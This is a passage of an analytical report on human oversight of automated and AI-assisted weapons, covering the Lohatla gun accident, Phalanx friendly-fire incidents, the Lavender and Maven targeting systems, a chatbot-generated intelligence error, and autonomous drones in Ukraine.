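The number of shells fired determines how long the officer had to stop the gun. Hosken and colleagues gave the rate of fire as 550 rounds a minute, or about nine a second. If that is the rate for one barrel, emptying a 250-round magazine would take 27 seconds, which is long enough for somebody to run to the gun and try a switch. Firing 15 to 20 shells would take about two seconds. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) combined the two versions, so that the officer failed to stop a burst lasting one-eighth of a second,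 which is too short for anyone to have even begun to try.

The figure of one-eighth of a second is doubtful, because at the published rate a barrel would fire only about one shell in that time. The figure comes from press reports of the minister's speech, including Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). The government's text has "under a second", which is still too short for 15 shells. Engelbrecht gives eight shells in two seconds, which is too few for the published rate. Fifteen to 20 shells in about two seconds would fit that rate, so somebody may have mixed up the figures.

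An officer may well have been beside the gun during the repair and may have tried to reach the controls. But one unsourced newspaper story is not enough to show that a trained operator at Lohatla tried to override the gun and failed.

### How many rounds a gun fires before anyone can react

The rate of fire allows a rough estimate of what an operator can prevent:

*rounds fired = rounds per minute ÷ 60 × seconds until the gun stops*

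One second is a reasonable reaction time for an operator who is already watching for a fault with a hand on the switch. An operator who needs two seconds to notice the fault, two to decide what to do and one to reach the switch would take five. These times are illustrative, and a confused operator could take much longer. Phalanx, a radar-controlled gun that defends ships, fires considerably faster than the Oerlikon. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives its rate of fire as 3,000 rounds a minute for early versions and up to 4,500 for later ones.

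| Gun | Rounds in 1 second | Rounds in 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Oerlikon, one barrel | 9 | 46 |
| Phalanx, early version | 50 | 250 |
| Phalanx, later version | 75 | 375 |

If the burst at Lohatla lasted two seconds, an operator who reacted within one second might have kept about half the shells from being fired, while one who took five seconds would have reached the switch three seconds after the last shell. The gun's swing to the left might have given some warning, but the minister did not say how long it took. A Phalanx may also finish a short burst before anyone reacts, so the table shows the most rounds it could fire in the time an operator takes to react.

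### The burst that hit USS Missouri

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship Missouri was shelling an Iraqi-held island when an Iraqi shore battery fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile towards the allied ships. The Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that can draw a missile away from its target. The frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles away with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. According to the US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, the gun malfunctioned "for some reason" and fired a quick burst at the chaff.

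The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit his ship. One went through thin metal and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt. A British destroyer shot down the Silkworm with a missile.

The crews had decided to release chaff and to leave the Jarrett's gun in automatic mode, but according to the Pentagon, nobody ordered the burst. Of the three accidents described here, this one most clearly involved a gun selecting a target by itself. The gun may have been working as designed, because chaff is supposed to look like a target on radar. If so, repairing it would not have prevented the accident.

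The Missouri's crew switched the ship's own four Phalanxes from standby to automatic engagement, but the guns did not fire, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*.

### The aircraft that Yugiri shot down

On 4 June 1996, an American A-6E attack aircraft was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during an exercise west of Hawaii. The ship's Phalanx was supposed to shoot at the target but hit the aircraft, which caught fire and began to spin. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up.

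A Japanese navy official first suggested a mechanical problem (The Virginian-Pilot's *JAPAN ACCIDENTALLY DOWNS U.S. FIGHTER* (1996)). The Japanese investigation later blamed two officers, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *HUMAN ERROR CITED IN DOWNING OF NAVY PLANE BY JAPANESE* (1996). The gun aimed itself by radar, but the investigation found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the ship had confirmed the aircraft's position, and that the captain had failed to notice the mistake.

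How much longer the officer should have waited depends on the length of the tow cable, which is disputed. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft. At 340 knots, it would have passed the same point about 23 seconds later, leaving plenty of time for a careful officer to let the aircraft pass first. A Japanese official said the cable was only 100 metres long, which would have made the gap about 0.6 seconds, too short for any officer to time an order. If that figure is right, the exercise was unsafe however well the crew performed.

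### Why navies let the gun decide

Navies accept these risks because a missile also leaves very little time. Phalanx is the last defence, for use when a ship's missiles, jamming and decoys have all failed, and its range is only about a mile. Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)* gives the Silkworm's speed as 605 knots, or roughly 310 metres a second:

*1,609 metres ÷ 311 metres per second ≈ 5.2 seconds*

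An operator who needed five seconds to approve the shot would leave the gun a fifth of a second to destroy the missile. A missile flying twice as fast would hit the ship before the operator had finished. Requiring approval for each burst would therefore make the gun nearly useless. The same delay makes people too slow to stop a burst fired by mistake.

Defenders of automatic fire can also cite the attack on the American frigate Stark, though the ship's Phalanx gun may have been faulty. In May 1987, two missiles from an Iraqi aircraft hit the ship in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The captain said he had kept the Phalanx in manual mode, in which it does not open fire, to avoid hitting friendly ships or aircraft. Investigators suspected that the gun had not been fully working, because it should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode and the captain said he heard none (Los Angeles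 Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*), so switching it to automatic might not have saved the ship.

The defenders are right that a gun needs to fire automatically once a missile is within a mile, but it does not need to be in automatic mode all day. Ships can often detect a missile well before then. The Missouri's crew left their guns on standby until a missile was on its way, which kept the decision with people while they still had time to make it.

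### Safeguards that do not depend on reaction time

The safeguards that still work at this speed are mostly ones that people put in place before the gun fires.

A *fixed firing sector* is a range of directions in which the gun may shoot. The Oerlikon's computer could enforce one in electric mode. On the Jarrett, a sector that excluded the Missouri would have prevented the burst from hitting it, but the Jarrett could not have used its gun on that side. Because ships move, the crew would also have to keep changing the sector. The Missouri was outside the gun's effective range, but the rounds flew beyond that range and hit it.

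*Physical stops* limit the gun even when its software or drive fails. This independence matters for the same reason NORAD needed a second kind of sensor, because one fault should not be able to make both the gun and its safeguard fail. A computer's command to stay within an arc may have no effect if the part that should carry it out has broken. The stop also has to be strong enough, unlike the rope and poles in Young's trials.

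A cleared range protects people even if the stops fail. The guns at Lohatla stood in a row for instruction, so seven crews would be in the line of fire if the end gun turned sideways. The army could have moved those crews away while the repaired gun fired its first few rounds. That would have taken some training time, but the army would not have needed to know about the faulty pin.

*The decision to switch the gun on* is the safeguard that leaves the most to the operator. Before switching to automatic, a crew can check where friendly ships and aircraft are. Commanders tried to do this by keeping Patriot's launchers on standby, and drone crews can do it by setting limits before launch. The decision can still go wrong, as when the Yugiri's gunnery officer gave his order too early. But a crew can rehearse it, and a second officer can check it, if they have more than a few seconds in the exercise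 or in combat.

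## Human review of computer-generated target lists in Gaza and Iran

Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza, and the Maven Smart System, which the US military used against Iran, are decision-support systems. They help people find and choose targets, but people order the strikes, so neither is an autonomous weapon. Their use still tests the argument for human operators, because the person who reviews each target is the safeguard against errors in the software and its data.

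In principle, a person reviewing a target list has far more time than someone supervising a Phalanx gun. A building doesn't move, so an army can let a reviewer spend ten minutes or a whole day checking it before anyone drops a bomb. The value of the review depends on how much time reviewers get in practice and whether they see anything that could show that the target is wrong.

### How Lavender chose names

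The public knows about Lavender mainly through an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published on 3 April 2024. The AI Incident Database's *'Lavender'* (2024) reproduces most of the text. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with the targeting software. The Guardian's similar report is not independent confirmation, because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

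The officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed militants in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Intelligence staff checked the evidence of each man's rank, found his house and worked out when he was there, all by hand. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever his rank. There were tens of thousands of them, and Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

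The army reportedly gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and it learned which characteristics they shared. It then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine" and gives examples of such characteristics, including changing phones every few months and belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

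The army chose the threshold score that made someone a potential target. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said the list reached 37,000 names at its peak, but the number changed all the time depending on where the army set this threshold. When targets ran out, he said, the army attacked people with lower scores. At times the army also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence workers as potential targets.

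### A check that took 20 seconds

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had correctly linked 90% of them to Hamas. According to +972's sources, the army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone. For junior militants, the officer's only remaining check of identity was to make sure that the target was a man, because the military wings of both groups have no women. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name and reviewed dozens a day. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

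If B. is right, approval had become a formality, much as Hawley described for Patriot crews. This check could only remove women who had been listed by mistake. If a list of 1,000 names contained 100 mistakes, 20 of them women, removing those 20 would leave 80 mistakes among 980 names, lowering the error rate from 10% to about 8%.

B. said that the most common mistake occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man. The reviewer would hear a man's voice and approve the strike. Listening for ten minutes instead of 20 seconds might not have helped much unless the reviewer had evidence that the phone had changed hands.

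An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 wrong names on a list of 37,000. The sample was probably large enough, since a random check of 400 names would give the rate to within about three percentage points. The greater problem is that the rate applied only to the threshold in use at the time. People with lower scores resemble known militants less, so lowering the threshold probably increased the share of mistakes. The 90% accuracy figure also depends on who counts as a member of Hamas. One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers.

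Some of the harm that the officers described resulted from human decisions, and better identity checks would not have prevented it. They said that the army preferred to attack junior militants at home, usually at night, because they were easier to find there, and that in the first weeks it allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each of them. One officer said that he had decided on his own to add about 1,200 targets to the software that tracked people to their homes, because the number of attacks had fallen.

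### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this in its response to the Guardian. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, and said the database was not a list of confirmed targets.

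The IDF also described a different procedure, in which its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own additional restrictions. It said commanders then weigh the expected military advantage against the expected civilian harm for each target individually, and do not strike when that harm would be excessive. The IDF "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

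Days after the investigation appeared, Israel publicly defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets, UPI reported. The legal commentary *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) observes that the IDF does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The IDF disputes claims about what the software decides and how carefully people check the results.

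The two accounts are partly compatible. The IDF described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did, and a hurried officer might treat a 20-second check as the required independent examination. But the accounts conflict on whether any software rated people. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants and said the army had used it in Gaza in 2021. He also insisted that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". His lecture makes the IDF's general denial hard to accept, although it does not show how the army used Lavender after October 2023.

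The evidence for the speed of review is weaker. Four of the six officers gave the figure of 37,000, but the figure of 20 seconds comes mainly from B., and other teams may have worked differently. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the available evidence points to speed rather than accuracy, but that nobody can fully assess the claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems. According to The Cove, an Australian Army discussion site, if +972's sources are right, the procedure could not cope with the pace, and if the IDF is right, the procedure was adequate but the army has not documented it well enough for outsiders to verify.

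### How long it takes to review 37,000 names

The reported figures allow a simple calculation:

*total review time = number of names × time for each name*

| Time for each name | Total | For 20 officers working ten hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | about 206 hours | 1 day |
| 2 minutes | about 1,230 hours | 6 days |
| 10 minutes | about 6,170 hours | 31 days |

Before attacking someone Lavender had marked, the army still had to locate the person and consider the civilians nearby. No published figure shows how many of the 37,000 marked people the army attacked or even reviewed. The officers disagree about how long the attacks on junior militants lasted. One said that the army stopped the mass bombing of them after a week or two, mainly to save bombs. If so, the 20-second checks would have had little time to matter, since the army reportedly approved the lists for automatic use only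 about two weeks into the war. Another officer said that the army came to target everyone Lavender had marked, but only some weeks later.

Reviewing every name for ten minutes, 30 times as long as the check B. described, would have taken 6,170 hours, or about three years of work for one person. With 100 reviewers, the army could have finished in about six days. One officer who defended the lists said that a junior militant was not worth the "manpower and time". If that was the army's reasoning, reviewers were short of time largely because the army chose to allow so little time for each name. It may also have had few qualified analysts to spare in the first weeks of a war, and a phone's location can go out of date while a name waits for review.

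### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers. By late September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon had not released its investigation, so most of what follows comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

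The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a military facility. Satellite images showed a fence between the school and the base by 2016, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, and brightly painted walls and play markings on the ground by 2018. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. Analysts looked at the building again in later years but did not correct the entry, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

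The targeting system warned that some of its records were old. CNN reported in July 2026 that senior commanders had approved some of the targets with old records anyway. Two of its sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said that these approvals contributed directly to the strike on the school. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, adds that analysts had updated records of mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites like the school largely unverified.

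If CNN's sources are right, the commanders were better informed than the crew of the Gettysburg, who did not know that their IFF equipment had failed. The commanders had a warning about the target and the authority to remove it from the list, and the target was a fixed building. It is unclear how many other targets carried the same warning. If hundreds did, commanders may have come to treat it as routine.

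The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to protect civilians. The team at Central Command, which also ran this war, had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the school before the strike. Such reviews had become usual but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have revealed the mistake.

### What Maven did and did not do

The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data so that staff can plan and coordinate operations, including strikes. Staff entered the Minab site, still classified as military, into Maven along with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken staff hours in past conflicts. With Maven, much of the work took several minutes, people involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times.

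Officials said that some staff at Central Command relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, said, however, that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence of an error in its software.

No published evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned or that it chose the school without human involvement. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point and cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who said that people made the final decision on what to attack and when. It is not known how much Maven's ranking, rather than a planner's choice, put the site on the first day's list. Nor has anyone said publicly whether the people who approved the strike saw the database's warning on the same screen.

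Central Command claimed that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. That is one every 86 seconds, but this was not the time available to review each target. The Minab compound was probably on a list that the United States had built over decades. Fifty analysts could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets in two ten-hour days. Officials say, however, that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first strike left less time to finalise the list.

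### Changes reported in September

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. Central Command also tightened its own procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Bloomberg reported dozens of adjustments to Maven and new public sources of data on where civilians are, as relayed by the Russian news site 72news.ru in *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*.

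The public data may be the most useful addition because, like NORAD's second kind of sensor, it is independent of the first source. Software that only rereads the military database would find the same false classification, although it could flag the entry as old. Public sources could have revealed the mistake. Reuters reported that a scan of Iranian business listings found the school.

Central Command is now using Maven for a task that some of its staff wrongly thought the system already performed. This could increase automation bias. Some defence officials and experts privately told Bloomberg that a repeat of Minab was still quite likely.

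### The report about a Chinese ship

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells a September 2026 CNN report of another near-disaster from the same war. That spring, an analyst at US Special Operations Command put intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

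The military prepared to intercept the ship. Four sources told CNN about the plan, according to Report.az's *AI-generated report nearly triggered US operation on Chinese ship* (2026). Two said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the AI-generated report and discovered both the chatbot's role and its mistake. In one source's judgement, the report "almost started a war".

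Nobody has said publicly what made the officials look again, what they compared the report with, or whether they were following a procedure. These details, missing from CNN's account, matter most for judging human review. If officials always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, the safeguard worked, though very late. If somebody happened to become suspicious, the outcome was mostly luck. Petrov, by contrast, explained his reasons afterwards. CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

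The analyst was the first person who could have caught the mistake, but did not. Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias, which is plausible, but nobody has reported whether the analyst tried to check the chatbot's answer. The mistake was harder for later readers to catch because the report looked like ordinary intelligence and did not show that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking AI-produced information, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

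The operation also involved a single ship and would take hours to prepare, so senior people had reason and time to ask where the claim had come from. It is much harder to give the same attention to one building on a list of 1,000.

### Too little time, or mistakes people would make anyway

One explanation for these failures is that software produces targets faster than people can check them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes former officials who make this argument, and reports that 13,000 targets had been struck in Iran after a month. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that armies use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. B. described the same pressure in Gaza, where superiors shouted at officers to bring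 them more targets.

The other explanation is that people have always made these mistakes and software can reduce them. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the strongest version of this argument. Its sources, who include former military officials, said people had compiled the faulty target list and missed both the changes in the satellite images and public information about the school. They thought AI would have been unlikely to miss these, because it can compare far more images and records than an analyst. In August 2021, before Maven became central to American operations, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification.

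Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, also blamed the people responsible. According to The Decoder, he said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career over two decades until by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He has an obvious interest in defending the programme he started, but a shortage of trained staff would have caused trouble even without it.

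Ordinary human error and haste were each partly to blame at Minab. The false entry was years old, so the rush in February did not cause it, but the rush helps explain why commanders disregarded the warning. If +972's sources are right, haste is the better explanation in Gaza, because the army knew of a large error rate and removed the checks that might have caught the mistakes. Neither explanation fits the Chinese ship well, because the chatbot introduced a new error and there was no long list to review. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad officers had always failed to question their data, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

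Software could also make each strike more accurate and still lead to more mistakes in total. If an army attacks 100 targets a day and 2% are wrong, it makes two mistakes a day. If software halves the error rate but lets the army attack 1,000 targets a day, the army makes ten. It could therefore be true both that AI makes targeting more accurate and that it kills more civilians by mistake.

To decide between the explanations, independent investigators would have to compare the share of wrong strikes with and without the software, for similar targets and under the same rules on civilian harm. They would need a random sample of strikes, since journalists mostly hear about the worst ones. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), so investigators would need records from earlier campaigns to study strikes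 made without it.

Armies could more easily test the reviewers by planting known mistakes in practice lists and giving reviewers 20 seconds, two minutes or ten minutes per target, with either the original data or fresh information from another source. If reviewers catch many more mistakes with more time, lack of time is the main problem. If extra time makes little difference until they get fresh information, the data matters more. Laboratory experiments on automation bias have used somewhat similar tests.

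Records of real reviews would help too, especially how often reviewers reject a target. If 10% of the names on a list are wrong and reviewers reject 1% of the list, they cannot have caught more than a tenth of the mistakes. The IDF has not published rejection rates for Gaza. The Cove proposes that units record the model, its confidence and the checks people made for every strike based on an AI recommendation, and that a second person approve the riskier strikes. The Pentagon's Minab investigation has been nearly complete for months, according to officials who described it, but it is unclear how much of the report will become public.

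## Drones that attack with no operator connected, in Ukraine

An analyst reviewing a target list can remove a wrong target until the moment of attack, but nobody can do this for a drone that has lost its radio link or never had one. In 2026, people on the Ukrainian side described two attacks by such drones. The first reportedly killed Russian soldiers near the town of Bakhmut about two years earlier, and the second killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia in July. If these accounts are right, the people who launched the drones could influence the result only before take-off.

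### How software takes over from the pilot

The pilot of a small attack drone usually depends on two radio signals, one that carries commands to the drone and one that carries the camera's picture back. A jammer drowns out a signal by transmitting noise on the same frequency. Jamming is strongest close to the jammer, and armies put jammers near whatever they want to protect, so pilots often lose the picture just before the drone reaches its target. Other jammers block satellite navigation, which leaves the drone unable to determine its position reliably.

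The simplest remedy for a lost link is a lock-on. The pilot selects a target on the screen while the link still works, and the software then tracks the target and steers the drone towards it. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a Russian news site's summary of a New York Times investigation, this was until recently the only way either side had used machine vision on a large scale. Such a drone is fail-safe in Scharre's terms, but the pilot can't call off the attack if a civilian walks up to the target after the link has failed.

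Other software replaces satellite navigation. The V2U, a Russian attack drone, navigates by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. This guides the drone to a place but does not determine what it attacks there.

The larger step is to let the software search for targets. Soldiers specify an area and the kinds of object to attack, and the drone attacks whatever matches. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, writes that the systems he had examined a few months earlier could navigate and complete a strike despite jamming, but a person still had to choose the target. A searching drone chooses the target itself, which makes it fail-deadly in Scharre's terms.

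### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test on the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to the Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV (2026), a military unit launched ten quadcopters, which flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for targets and attacked them. The drones sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

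The soldiers could not watch the attack, so they sent piloted drones to look at the area afterwards. Kokhanovskyy said that these found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". No recording shows an autonomous drone hitting anyone, so the autonomous drones' role is inferred, and on an active front something else could have killed the soldiers who were found.

Kokhanovskyy was not at the test. He did not name the unit, and Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer New Scientist's questions. *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, on the Hungarian site PCWPlus, reports that his present company took no part in the test, although he claimed first-hand knowledge of it. He also makes drones for a living, so he benefits if people believe that the technology works. In August, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told the New York Times that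 Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. His statement makes Kokhanovskyy's account more credible, but it is weaker evidence than the missing footage would be.

Even if the account is entirely true, it doesn't explain what happened to most of the drones. Ten drones made about three known hits, so if each could attack only once, about seven are unaccounted for. Those may have crashed, struck the same truck as another drone, or hit something not seen on the later flights. Nobody knows what they attacked, so the drones' error rate can't be estimated.

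"We never applied it more widely," Kokhanovskyy said of the technology. One academic who spoke to New Scientist took this as a sign that drones fight better with a person in the loop. Another possible reason is that Ukraine bans AI from the final stage of targeting, though the government was discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the ban. The Ukrainian outlet InternetUA (2026) cites the planning such an attack requires and the danger of hitting civilians or one's own side. It also quotes a Ukrainian commander as saying that his pilots used only semi-autonomous drones and that people always made the key decisions. Kokhanovskyy's next project, a battery of 64 interceptor drones, requires a person only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

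### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* identifies the three people killed as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

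Investigators examined wreckage from this attack and others in the area. They found cameras and Jetson Orin modules, which are small computers that the American chip maker Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Air defence officials said the drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which had transmitted radio signals. The computer was not encrypted, so experts could read its contents. They found pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object that the drone was trained to recognise and attack.

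Ukrainian officers concluded from this that Russian operators had sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software had then chosen a target there, probably the propane tanks. "Machines are making decisions to strike," said Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences.

The evidence that the drone had no pilot is stronger than the evidence that its software chose the target. With no antenna and no radio signal, the drone almost certainly had no pilot. But a missile can fly to a fixed point without a pilot, so the missing antenna alone does not show that software chose the target. The list of objects in the code makes it likely that the drone could choose a target, but does not show which object it had selected on 6 July. Because the drone crashed before reaching its target, investigators could not identify that object from the crash site.

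Outsiders have also had to trust one side in the war for much of this information. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that they contained its modules. Meduza points out that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Homeland Security Newswire more cautiously describes that drone as having "apparently no antenna".

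Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. According to *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, on the Greek site Newsbeast, she has also written that Russia's image-recognition technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation. Both descriptions can be right, since people chose the petrol station and software apparently chose the spot within it.

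The three deaths do not prove that the drone needed an operator. The software may have made the attack less accurate, and a pilot with a working camera might well have flown around the building. But a pilot who completed the mission would have blown up propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, which could have killed more people. An operator would have protected the people there only by refusing to attack, and the operators who launched the drone had already chosen to attack this civilian site.

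### More autonomous Molniyas

The drone of 6 July was one of many. Ukraine says that Russia began testing autonomous Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia in May. Ukrainian interceptor drones first shot down AI-equipped Molniyas near the city in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). On 3 July, three days before the deaths, the radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, warned that Russia had started using them there in large numbers and that drone detectors no longer helped, the Ukrainian outlet DSnews (2026) reports. The common detectors that people on the ground relied on for warning listen for radio signals, which these drones do not send because they have no link to an operator.

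By October, Beskrestnov was reporting dozens of autonomous Molniyas a day near Zaporizhzhia, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. In the week from 29 October, Russia launched 7,947 Molniya and Lancet drones, or more than 1,100 a day, according to the General Staff's count in UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces neutralized nearly 91% of Russian "Molniya*. If "dozens" means fewer than 100, the autonomous Molniyas near Zaporizhzhia were less than a tenth of that daily total. In December, UNIAN's *Russia has begun using new Molniya-13 attack drones* (2026) still described the Molniya as a drone whose operator sees only the picture from a front camera.

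Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told the BBC that automatic target recognition was still making many errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). Even so, he expected Russia to put AI into more of its long-range drones and cheap cruise missiles in 2027.

Fedorov said Ukraine had tested its own fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea in recent months, against fuel stores and military equipment. By late August, nobody had reported any deaths from those tests.

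### The case for removing the operator

One of Ukraine's reasons for using these drones is the danger to drone crews. Since 2024, a Russian unit called Rubicon has hunted them well behind the front. The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and that wounded soldiers now wait one to three days for evacuation. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a government has a moral duty to spare soldiers any dangerous job a machine can do.

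Ukraine also has too few soldiers. When Fedorov became defence minister, he said that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and that two million men were avoiding mobilisation. Frontline units have 50% to 60% of the soldiers they are supposed to have, and some have only 30%. Fedorov concluded that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV [drone] operators from the battlefield". He wanted first to let them fly drones from anywhere in the country, and ultimately to make the drones fully autonomous.

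Controlling drones from a safe distance would remove most of the danger to crews and keep a person in the loop. Ukraine has shown that this can work on the ground, where its armed robots held frontline positions for 45 days in late 2025 while operators controlled them from safe places. Remote control does less to reduce the number of people needed, however, because each drone may still need a pilot.

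Operator control also depends on a link, which makes jamming a stronger argument for autonomy than the losses are. If a drone could attack only while connected, the enemy could stop the attack with a jammer. Both armies partly avoid this by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits their range and can snag or break. A lock-on works in many of the remaining cases, as long as the pilot can choose the target before the link fails. Full autonomy adds most where jamming reaches so far out that the pilot never sees the target.

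Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy targets a week in pictures from drones and cameras, or about one every 50 seconds. People are supposed to confirm them. The Cipher Brief asks whether it might sometimes be more ethical to admit that people cannot keep up than to pretend that they check everything.

The arithmetic is less hopeless than that rate suggests:

*100 reviewers × 40 hours ÷ 12,000 targets = 20 minutes for each target*

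An army at half strength may not have 100 trained reviewers to spare. That is a shortage of staff, like the one the Israeli army had with its target lists in Gaza. An army could also skip the less important targets. The numbers alone aren't evidence that software would choose well among the targets nobody has time to check.

### Ray Ramos's case for judgement

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, argues against removing the person from the decision to kill. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in orderly airspace, where there is little to confuse them. But he objects to using them in close ground combat against enemies who hide among civilians.

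Ramos writes that soldiers judge a scene by inferring what people intend from their behaviour and surroundings, whereas software compares patterns of pixels with patterns it has learned. A child crouching by a road, for example, might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and someone at an upstairs window might be hanging out washing or getting ready to shoot. He argues that more data and computing power will not close this gap between soldiers and software.

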